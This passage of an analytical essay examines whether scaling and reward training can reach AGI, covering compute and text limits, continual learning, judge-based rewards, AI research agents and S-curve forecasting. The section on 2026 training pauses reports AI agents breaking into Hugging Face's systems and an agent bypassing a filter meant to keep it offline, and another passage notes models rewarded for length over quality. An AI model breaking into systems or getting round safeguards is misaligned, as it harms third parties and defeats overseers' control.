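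Companies are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6 times. This directly helps reward training, because the model has to run to produce its attempts.

How much electricity will limit growth is harder to judge. The power that leading AI supercomputers need has doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt. Five more doublings would bring a single site to 32 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State, which Epoch AI puts at 31. It's hard to imagine a utility supplying that to one customer in 2031. But a company can split a training run between sites, and large power plants take only two to six years to build. Power shortages would therefore hold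 growth to the pace at which utilities and companies can add supply, which could be much slower than doubling every year.

### The supply of human text

Human text comes closest to a fixed limit, because people write new text much more slowly than companies increase their compute. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, Epoch estimates the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects models to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

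Under the usual rule for pretraining, model size and the amount of text should both grow as the square root of compute. If pretraining compute grows five times a year, the text for each run has to grow about 2.2 times a year. A company that uses 30 trillion tokens today would need all 300 trillion in less than three years. If pretraining compute grows more slowly because companies put more of their compute into reward training, the text will last longer.

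When the text runs out, companies can no longer improve models by adding fresh text, but training can continue. They can train larger models on the same text, go over it several times, or use other data such as video, though each probably helps less than the same amount of fresh text would. They can also put the extra compute into reward training, in which models write their own attempts, and the supply of those has no fixed limit.

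But the attempts can't fully replace text, because reward training adds less breadth than pretraining and works best on tasks that a program can check. A shortage of text would therefore do the most to hold back abilities that models don't yet have and that are hard to check.

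## Abilities that current training may not supply

People who think AGI needs new methods usually point to one of three weaknesses. Models don't keep learning once they are in use, they need far more practice than people do, and they struggle with tasks that can't be scored automatically. If current methods can fix these weaknesses, there is little reason left to think that AGI needs new methods.

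### Why new training erases old knowledge

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the main training ends. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Researchers first saw this in toy networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

A hypothetical network with two weights, a and b, shows how new training can undo earlier learning. For the input (x, y), its output is ax + by. Suppose the correct output for (1, 1) is 2, and training has settled on a = 1 and b = 1. The network is then trained to output 0 for (1, 0). Only a affects that output, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves b unchanged. The network now gives the correct output for (1, 0), but its output for (1, 1) has dropped from 2 to 1.

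| Stage | Weights | Output for (1, 1), correct: 2 | Output for (1, 0), correct: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the old lesson | a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new lesson only | a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After training on both together | a = 0, b = 2 | 2 | 0 |

The network had room for both answers, but it forgot the old one because nothing in the new training penalised the change. One remedy is replay, mixing some old examples in with the new ones. Another is to allow only changes that leave the old output unchanged. Here that means raising b by as much as a falls, which leads to the same weights as replay. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both approaches, along with methods that protect the most important weights or give each task some weights of its own.

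People forget too, but gradually. The usual explanation is that the brain learns with two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap little, so a new memory disturbs few old ones. The neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. A language model's context, the text it can work with at one time, takes in new information immediately without changing the weights. So it seems too strong to say, as Transformer does, that language models can't learn continually because nothing in them does the hippocampus's job. But a deployed model lacks a way to move the useful part of that new information into its weights.

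Forgetting does affect large models. In experiments that Hou and colleagues review, further training on instructions weakened models' specialist knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the damage grew with model size from 1 to 7 billion weights. But some of the loss was recoverable, because the models still had the knowledge and had stopped applying it to the task. When other researchers trained models of up to 10 billion weights on new text mixed with a small amount of the original data, the models lost almost none of their old ability. So Transformer exaggerates when it says that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned.

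Reward training also causes less forgetting than training on examples that someone else wrote. A model that learns from its own attempts adjusts behaviour that was already fairly likely, so it tends to stay closer to the original model. This suggests that companies can add skills in stages with the methods they already use, as long as they choose the data and test the result before release. A model that learned from each customer as it worked would have neither safeguard. Malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could gradually damage its existing knowledge.

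### Workarounds for fixed weights

Companies therefore freeze a model's weights when they release it and keep it up to date in other ways. The simplest is to put more text in the context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, but METR allowed OpenAI's o3 16 million tokens for a single software task. For longer jobs, a program can store notes or documents outside the model and fetch them when they seem relevant. A company can also train a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen model. This takes little compute and works for small changes, but it can't add a large new skill. Finally, the company can retrain the model and release a new version every few months.

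These methods give a model access to a record of the past, which isn't the same as learning from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many tests supply old conversations and then ask questions about them. A good score shows that the system can find things in its history. To show that it has learned, researchers need to see that feedback makes its later work better than that of a copy without the same experience.

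*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and sales prediction. One task uses a database of Amazon product reviews with obscure labels and inconsistent formats. For instance, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent answers 40 questions about the database. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries for each question and gets a higher reward for using fewer. An agent that works out the conventions early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent also has to notice that some of what it learned is out of date.

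They ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question, and calculated

gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r_exp is the average reward with experience, r_fresh is the average without it, and r_max is the highest possible average. If a system averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

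That is about what the best system achieved. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when it kept the whole history in its context. When the same model had to keep its own notes instead, the gain fell to 18.2%. A system that maintained a "playbook" of lessons gained only 8.6% and cost more to run than any other. Agents often stuck to mistaken early beliefs even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

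Even a perfect learner couldn't reach the maximum score, because it would know nothing special about the database at the first question, so the low scores don't mean that a person would have learned four times as much. Compressing the history also worked better than the notes did. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, a leaderboard with slightly different figures, the coding agent Claude Code, which summarises its history automatically, gained 24.1% with Sonnet 4.6, the same as the version that kept everything. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that adding a memory system to a model would be enough.

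### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Anthropic's leaders expected faster progress. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would count as progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

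Research published in 2026 fits Patel's forecast better. Google researchers proposed a model with a waking phase and a sleep phase, as DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* explains. While awake, the model holds new information in a short-term memory. During sleep, it stops taking input, moves that information into newly added weights, and practises on material it generates itself. This directly addresses the missing transfer from context to weights. It also resembles the way sleep seems to make some human memories more permanent.

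Researchers at Georgia Tech developed a simpler method, Synapse, which uses one language model to write news articles, questions and sample answers about new events, then trains another model on them. They tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, so no model could already know the answers. Google's open model Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% after one of the best alternative methods, according to Inc. Russia. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and an ordinary database search did better on those. Another limitation is that Synapse teaches facts, while someone in a new job mostly needs to learn skills.

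*Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom, describes a November preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights inspected and edited some of them itself, without ordinary training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But most sessions produced no useful edit, and smaller models' edits broke them. Continual learning aims to accumulate gains, but these did not accumulate because each session started again from the original weights.

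Researchers have several ways to add knowledge to a trained model, but none of these studies shows a model getting steadily better at a real job over months. On the public evidence, Douglas's prediction was too optimistic, though a company could have a better method that it hasn't published.

### Learning to drive in 50 hours

At an average of 30 miles an hour, a teenager's 50 supervised hours of driving cover 1,500 miles. Waymo's system has driven 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as far, which makes the gap in sample efficiency look enormous.

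Comparing a teenager's driving practice with Waymo's mileage ignores what the teenager learned before driving. By 16, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 93,000 hours of experience of how people and objects move. Waymo's 200 million miles take about 6.7 million hours at 30 miles per hour. If all of the teenager's waking life counts as preparation, Waymo has needed about 70 times as much experience. Its mileage includes trips its cars made long after they could drive, which makes the system look slower to learn than it was, but excludes billions of simulated miles, which has the opposite effect. The size of the gap depends on how much of a childhood helps with driving, but it is probably still large, though much smaller than the usual comparison suggests.

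Language models are in a similar position, because pretraining gives them something like a childhood. They can then learn some new tasks from a few examples in their context, as OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed clearly in 2020. The examples change the model's intermediate calculations but not its weights, so the learning is quick and disappears with the context.

If this in-context learning is good enough, slow learning during training matters much less. A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that training on enough different environments might do for action what pretraining did for common sense, and produce a general agent that takes notes and works out unfamiliar situations as it goes. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this, because it had to work out each game as it played. Its near-perfect score when it could keep its reasoning between moves suggests that most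 of its failures on the standard version came from poor memory rather than slow learning.

Longer tasks give a less encouraging picture. ByteDance fitted a curve to the average score of each model over its 12-hour runs:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half of it, and β controls the steepness. *EdgeBench* gives these fitted values for three of the models:

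| Model | Ceiling (S_max) | Hours to half the ceiling (t_mid) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.63 | 4.8 | 0.44 |

With these values, Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 0.51 after 12 hours, or 93% of its ceiling. Another 12 hours would add only about 0.02 to its score and about 0.03 to GPT-5.5's. A person is usually still improving on the second day of a 57-hour job. The ceilings are extrapolated, and hard tasks might cause some of the levelling off. But if the curves are right, learning in context is fast at first and levels off within about a day, so it isn't yet a substitute for learning that lasts.

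Sample efficiency could still improve as models do. Sceptics often assume that this will take a new algorithm, and Reed is doubtful about the industry's record on such algorithms. He cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the gains in intelligence per unit of compute to better data. This means that companies have not found ways for models to learn much more from each example, but also that models improved a great deal anyway.

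### Judges and rubrics

For judgement, research taste and management, the difficulty is that no program can tell whether the work is good. Companies can still use reward training if they replace the automatic check with an opinion. One way is to have a second model judge each answer. Another is a rubric, a list of criteria that experts write and a model applies. If criterion i has the weight w_i, and c_i is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

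reward = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_n c_n

A rubric that adds up points can rank a paper with a fatal flaw above a sound one. Suppose a rubric for research papers has ten criteria worth 0.1 each, and one is that the data can support the conclusion. A polished paper that fails only this criterion scores 0.9, while a sound but clumsily written paper that fails three minor ones scores 0.7. If GRPO compares only these two papers, it gives the unsound one an advantage of +1 and the sound one −1. Experts can fix this case by making the criterion compulsory, but to prevent the problem in general they would have to foresee every fatal flaw.

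A judge that gives one overall score can avoid this but makes errors of its own. Suppose its score is the true quality plus a random error, and that both follow a bell curve and are independent. The expected true advantage of an answer is then

σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²) × (its score − the average score)

where σ_q measures how much true quality varies and σ_e how much the errors do. If they vary equally, half of any lead in score is real. Training can cope with that, because random errors cancel out over many attempts. Consistent errors do not. If a judge slightly overrates long answers, every update favours length, and the model may eventually gain more from writing longer answers than from writing better ones. This is how DeepSeek ran into trouble when it trained R1 for too long against a model of people's preferences.

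Even automatic tests can leave out a lot of what experts care about. Reed notes that maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. A program can't easily check whether new code is readable or fits the rest of the project.

Management is even harder to train, because nobody can rerun a company's year with a different strategy and compare the results the way they could compare two drafts of a report. A model judge can only rate how sensible a plan looks, so training on its scores would mostly teach the model to write sensible-looking plans.

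### Two rejected papers

The most detailed evidence on research without a checker comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

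| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one software bug. Most of the team's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial hypotheses were also close to the ones the human researchers had started with.

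The agents misjudged what their evidence showed. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, got a negative result and gave the ideas up. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other agent concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which one reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with most of their model budget unspent.

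The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. In fifteen rounds of revision, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments, as they needed to. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models judge research better than they do it, companies could use the judgements as rewards in training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Using that tool's verdicts as rewards would have encouraged the papers that the experts rejected.

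Some of the failures look easy to fix with training. A program can check whether an agent used its budget or kept to the page limit, which both agents exceeded. It is harder to score whether an agent knows when a dataset is too small to answer a question, though a company could build tasks with known answers in which small samples are misleading. The study therefore shows a gap in what the models could do in mid-2026, but not that closing it needs a new method.

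The study is also small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to defend. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that one model or setup caused the failures. Newer models such as Astra might do better. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from improving things they can measure.

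### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that these gaps pose a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon and think reward training will produce it. In his view, if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in building training environments for one skill after another, and if they won't, AGI isn't close.

Patel considers the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for web browsers and other widely used tools, but thinks much of a job is specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that a lab would need a separate training process for its own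 way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. He thinks people are valuable because they don't need someone to build a training process for each task.

The dilemma assumes that building environments and learning on the job are separate, but they might turn out to be the same. An AI system could detect that it is bad at some task, build practice tasks and a way to score them, run reward training on itself, and go back to work with the new skill. To the customer, the system would have learned on the job. The environments companies build by hand today would then be an early version of this process and useful practice for automating it.

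A reader of the essay described how this could work for a large group of AI systems. Suppose they need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies work at once and share what they learn. If a person takes a year to learn the job, the copies collect the required 1,000 years of experience in about five weeks. The group learns ten times as fast as the person, even though each copy learns very slowly. The reader also noted that this approach is limited, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. The same limit applies to the macrophage example if only one lab prepares its slides that way.

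Automated reward training is the best answer to Patel because it requires no new learning algorithm. But it needs models that can design good tasks and reliable scores for unfamiliar work, which they still did badly in METR's November tests. It is therefore most plausible where results are easy to check, such as with software tools and data formats, and least plausible for judgement. It would reduce the part of AGI that needs new methods but not eliminate it.

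A weaker kind of continual learning might not be enough for AGI either. A model could remember every customer's preferences and still be unable to do difficult work, just as pretraining gives models broad knowledge without much depth. Reward training has produced most of the depth, but only in the areas that companies train for. A more general reward might help. For example, a model could reason before predicting the next word of ordinary text and be rewarded based on how good the prediction is. This would need no specially built tasks, but it would use far more compute per word than pretraining and might do no better than spending the same compute on a larger model.

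Patel also cited AI companies' low revenue as evidence that models lack basic abilities. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he estimated that real AGI would bring in roughly 10,000 times what AI companies earn. If those wages total $30 trillion, they were about 1,000 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026 and about 290 times in August. The gap is still very large, but it shrank quickly even though models learned little on the job that year. The lack of continual learning has therefore held back their usefulness less than Patel expected.

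### Practice that AI companies can't get

The dilemma does not rule out that AI systems doing research will find the missing learning method themselves. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem people have worked on for decades. The reader who described the group of copies replied that the copies only have to speed up ordinary research.

Reed makes a different objection in his May 2026 essay. He argues that even if AI systems did all AI research, they would not quickly become superintelligent at everything else, because getting good at something takes practice and AI companies lack the data for it. Programming is the exception because code is text, so the internet holds an enormous record of people doing the work. There is no equivalent of GitHub, where programmers share code, for negotiating a ceasefire or raising money for a start-up.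 For most jobs, the internet holds only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Better sample efficiency would not help, in his view, if there are no examples to learn from. Simulations also depend on real data, because an AI system can't tell whether a simulated customer is realistic without access to real customers. Reed also argues that some of the data can't exist in advance. Nobody, perhaps not even the customers, knows what people will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

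Reed's argument is convincing against the idea that a company could reach superintelligence in every field while cut off from the rest of the world, but it is much weaker as an argument that AGI is far away. People start new jobs without records of the work and learn by doing it. An AI system with human sample efficiency could do the same once a company put it to work, and AI companies already have huge numbers of customers. Reed accepts that wide deployment would supply the data, but he expects it to be slow and expensive.

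He also doubts that automated researchers could design a good method for continual learning without real problems to test it on. Continual Learning Bench partly addresses this doubt. It has tasks with hidden regularities in six fields, and two or three experts checked each one for realism, each spending about two hours per round of checks. A company could commission thousands of such tasks. Researchers could then measure their methods against them, though a method that did well might still fail in a real office.

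### Who thinks new methods are needed

Many of the prominent researchers often listed as having "given up on scaling" made narrower claims. One of the clearest came from Yann LeCun, who said before he left Meta in 2025 that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI. His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which learn to predict the results of actions. Transformer reports that a robot using one of Meta's world models moved objects it had never seen, although such systems have so far managed only fairly short, specific tasks.

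Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and the period after it an age of research, "just with big computers". He agreed with Patel in late 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls forgetting "totally curable" with a method his group developed. Sequoia is an investment firm and Sutton was there to talk about his new company, so he had a reason to sound confident.

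Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that researchers could find a new architecture as much better than the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as the transformer was than the networks before it. He thought AI could help find it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, counts Altman among the sceptics because of this remark. The remark doesn't support that headline, because someone can believe that a better design exists without believing that AGI requires it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has put the chance that scaling will be enough at about even, so Marcus overstates Hassabis's doubt when he says he is "no longer on board".

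Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning, without a special effort. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims only that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually, which could be true without AGI.

In March 2025, AAAI (2025) published a survey in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling current AI approaches would achieve AGI, alongside a report by a panel of 24 experts. The survey result is harder to interpret than the views of any of these individuals. The question covered current AI approaches in general, not only language models. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder. They may have been less familiar than company researchers with unpublished results, but they also had a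 smaller financial stake in the answer. Respondents could also doubt that scaling is enough without thinking the missing method is far off. Companies had been using large-scale reward training on automatically checked tasks for only a few months when the survey came out, and respondents who did not count it as a "current approach" may have been right that AI needed something new.

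## Why an S-curve looks exponential before it bends

Even if companies fix every weakness in their current methods, progress could still level off because of a limit that nobody has identified. Fast growth so far can't rule this out, because the first part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential.

### The logistic equation

The standard S-curve is the solution of

y′ = k y (1 − y/L)

where y is the growing quantity, y′ is how fast it is increasing, k is the growth rate at the start and L is the ceiling. While y is small, 1 − y/L is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y nears the ceiling, that term shrinks to zero and growth stops. As a function of time t, with the inflection point at t0, the curve is

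y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

The exponential that it follows at the start is E = L e^(k(t − t0)), and dividing one by the other gives

y/E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t0))) = 1 − y/L

The percentage by which the S-curve is below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling, it is 50% below. The growth rate falls by the same percentages, so a doubling time that starts at four months is still under four and a half months at 10% of the ceiling and reaches eight months at the inflection point.

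### A bend that noise can hide for a year

Suppose time horizons follow an S-curve with a ceiling of 180 hours and an initial doubling time of four months, and have now reached 20 hours.

| Month | S-curve | Matching exponential | Shortfall, and fraction of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 22.5 hours | 11% |
| 4 | 36 hours | 45 hours | 20% |
| 8 | 60 hours | 90 hours | 33% |
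| 12 | 90 hours | 180 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 120 hours | 360 hours | 67% |
| 20 | 144 hours | 720 hours | 80% |

Going from 10% of the ceiling to 50% takes about 13 months. The ratio of the distance covered to the distance left, y/(L − y), doubles every four months along the whole curve. It rises ninefold, from 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling to 1 at 50%, which takes log2(9), or about 3.17, doublings.

If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, a reading of 90 hours in month 12 is compatible with the exponential's 180. Readings for several models would reduce this uncertainty, but a researcher also has to estimate the exponential from the same noisy data. Over the first 12 months in the table, the average doubling time is 5.5 months instead of four, and that slowdown could easily be temporary. By month 20 the gap between the curves is fivefold and hard to miss. Noise of this size can therefore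 hide a bend until about the inflection point, but not for long afterwards.

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which an exponential is a straight line. An S-curve loses its S shape on such a chart and becomes a line that gradually flattens, with nothing to mark the inflection point.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

In theory, three perfect measurements are enough to find the ceiling. If they are equally spaced in time, and u1, u2 and u3 are 1 divided by each of them, then

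1/L = (u1 u3 − u2²) / (u1 + u3 − 2 u2)

The first three values in the table, 20, 36 and 60 hours, give the correct ceiling of 180 hours. But if the third measurement comes out 10% too low, at 54 hours, the formula gives a ceiling of 84 hours. If it comes out 10% too high, at 66 hours, the formula gives no ceiling, because the percentage growth rate would then be rising.

More elaborate methods have the same difficulty. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data carry a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about what will eventually slow it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data stop around the middle of the curve.

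*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used some 35,000 fits to simulated data to test how much data is needed to estimate a curve's ceiling. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be less than 20% off, with 90% confidence. So a forecaster with much better data than AI research has can estimate the ceiling fairly well at the inflection point, when only one more doubling is left.

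Forecasts made before the inflection point tend to place it too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it spread, and the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Modis (2007), drawing on 15,000 to 20,000 of his own fits, reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. He compensates by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, unless there is reason to think that growth meets resistance very early.

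Forecasts of "peak oil" show how long such errors can last. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept increasing. These forecasters had plenty of data and were right that oil is finite. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adds the example of official forecasters who predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, while installations kept growing. His examples show that people often call a bend too early, but he picked them from a list of famous mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how often a predicted bend arrives.

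Knowing how a process works should make its ceiling easier to estimate. Sandberg and colleagues tested this with five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate. This probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because they had limited the ceiling in advance to between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer, and nobody can give an equally helpful range for AI.

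### Limits that leave no earlier mark

A logistic limit slows growth slightly from the beginning, so in principle perfect data would reveal it. But many real limits have no effect on the curve until an input runs short, because growth usually depends on several inputs and follows the scarcest one.

Suppose a company needs 10,000 new training tasks a month, its need doubles every four months, and its suppliers can build at most 640,000 a month. For two years the company gets every task it asks for, and its progress is exponential. Then its need reaches 640,000, and the supply of tasks starts to limit its progress. The data from the first two years would be the same if the suppliers could build ten times as many tasks.

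Sandberg and colleagues give a mathematical example in which they replace the term 1 − y/L in the logistic equation with the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. Growth is then exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling L, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

They also simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group and a large one, varying how immune each group was and how long its members took to become infectious. The two epidemics produced the same curve of cases for 18 days, then diverged sharply. The limit of a new technology's spread can be hard to see for a similar reason, because the early data come only from the keenest users and may contain no information about everyone else. The sceptics argue similarly that if most measured progress in AI so far has come from tasks that a program can check,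 even a smooth curve contains little information about future progress on tasks that no program can check.

### Airspeed and clock speed

The official airspeed record doubled between August 1955 and July 1962, from 1,323 to 2,681 km/h. At that pace it would have reached about 11,000 km/h by 1976. Instead, the American SR-71 spy plane set a record of 3,530 km/h that July. Smithsonian magazine's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History* notes that this was still the fastest flight by a piloted jet forty years later.

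Part of the limit was physical, because air friction heats a fast aircraft. Engineers were already discussing this "heat barrier" in the 1950s. But the X-15 rocket plane carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, so people could fly much faster than the SR-71 if someone paid for it. Alexander suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the SR-71's type of engine, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next type. He doesn't name anyone who made the economic prediction at the time.

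Growth in the clock speed of computer processors, the number of basic cycles they complete each second, slowed even more abruptly. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 million cycles a second in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in late 2004, so speeds had doubled about every two years. In October 2004, Intel cancelled a version that would have run at 4 billion. Two decades later, the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 billion.

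The cause was heat. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had shown in 1974 that smaller transistors could run faster without more heat per unit of area, because their voltage could fall as they shrank. By the early 2000s the voltage could hardly fall further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that chips were on course to produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor within a few years.

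Gelsinger based his warning on the physics of chips. The trend in clock speed showed no sign of a limit at the time, since speeds roughly tripled between early 2000 and late 2002. To foresee a limit on AI, forecasters need the same kind of knowledge of what progress depends on. They have this knowledge about compute and text, but not about how training turns these into general ability.

### The training pauses of 2026

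In 2026 AI companies imposed a limit on their own training that no curve fitted to past progress had included. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reward training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

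OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause covered other training of OpenAI's most capable models, as well as tests and any use of them with tools. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end.

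A short pause hardly changes an exponential. With a four-month doubling time, a company that loses two weeks falls about 8% behind its trend. If it then resumes its old pace, it reaches every later level two weeks late. Repeated pauses would matter more. If they took up a quarter of every year, the doubling time would lengthen from 4 months to 5.3.

They could also get longer as models become more capable, because a more capable agent can do more damage when something goes wrong. An S-curve bends because resistance increases with the level already reached. But how strong this resistance gets depends on managers and governments, who may decide differently if a competitor keeps going.

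Modis states that a logistic forecast assumes the future will contain the same types of events as the period the data come from, and he accepts an unprecedented event as a valid reason to doubt the forecast. The public record of AI progress before 2026 contained no comparable safety pause at a leading company. Pauses also make later data harder to interpret. If a company holds back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the published curve flattens even though the ability exists.

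### One S-curve on top of another

Exponential growth can continue after one technology reaches its ceiling if another takes over. Moore's law is the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article about the computing needs of genetics, describes it as many S-curves added together.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for the separate S-curves within Moore's law. Using data from Fairchild and Intel, they took the chip with the most transistors per square millimetre in each year from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Tenfold growth every nine years is a doubling every 2.7 years, so the waves together come fairly close to an exponential. But someone who looked at only one stretch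 of the data would have overestimated the long-run pace if the stretch was steep, and could have concluded that Moore's law was over if it was flat.

The midpoints of the six waves were 6 to 11 years apart, falling in about 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. The exact number of waves is uncertain, because Burg and Ausubel's search procedure favoured flat stretches and a company that releases new chips in generations will produce steps anyway. Still, in their statistical comparison, the waves scored better than an exponential that changed its rate once, even after the penalty for extra parameters.

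The next technology may not arrive on time. Modis calculated that a succession is smoothest when the new process has completed 3% of its growth as the old one reaches about 90%, but he meant this as advice on when to introduce a change, and inventors can't always follow it. In the case of airspeed, jets replaced propellers within a few years, but no later technology has replaced jets.

Faster exponential growth requires new technologies more often. If each technology yields a tenfold gain and ability doubles every four months, a new one has to take over about every 13 months. If new ones arrive every three years instead, ability doubles about every 11 months on average. Reward training arrived while companies could still scale up pretraining, so the switch caused no obvious gap in progress, but one smooth switch is weak evidence that the next will be smooth.

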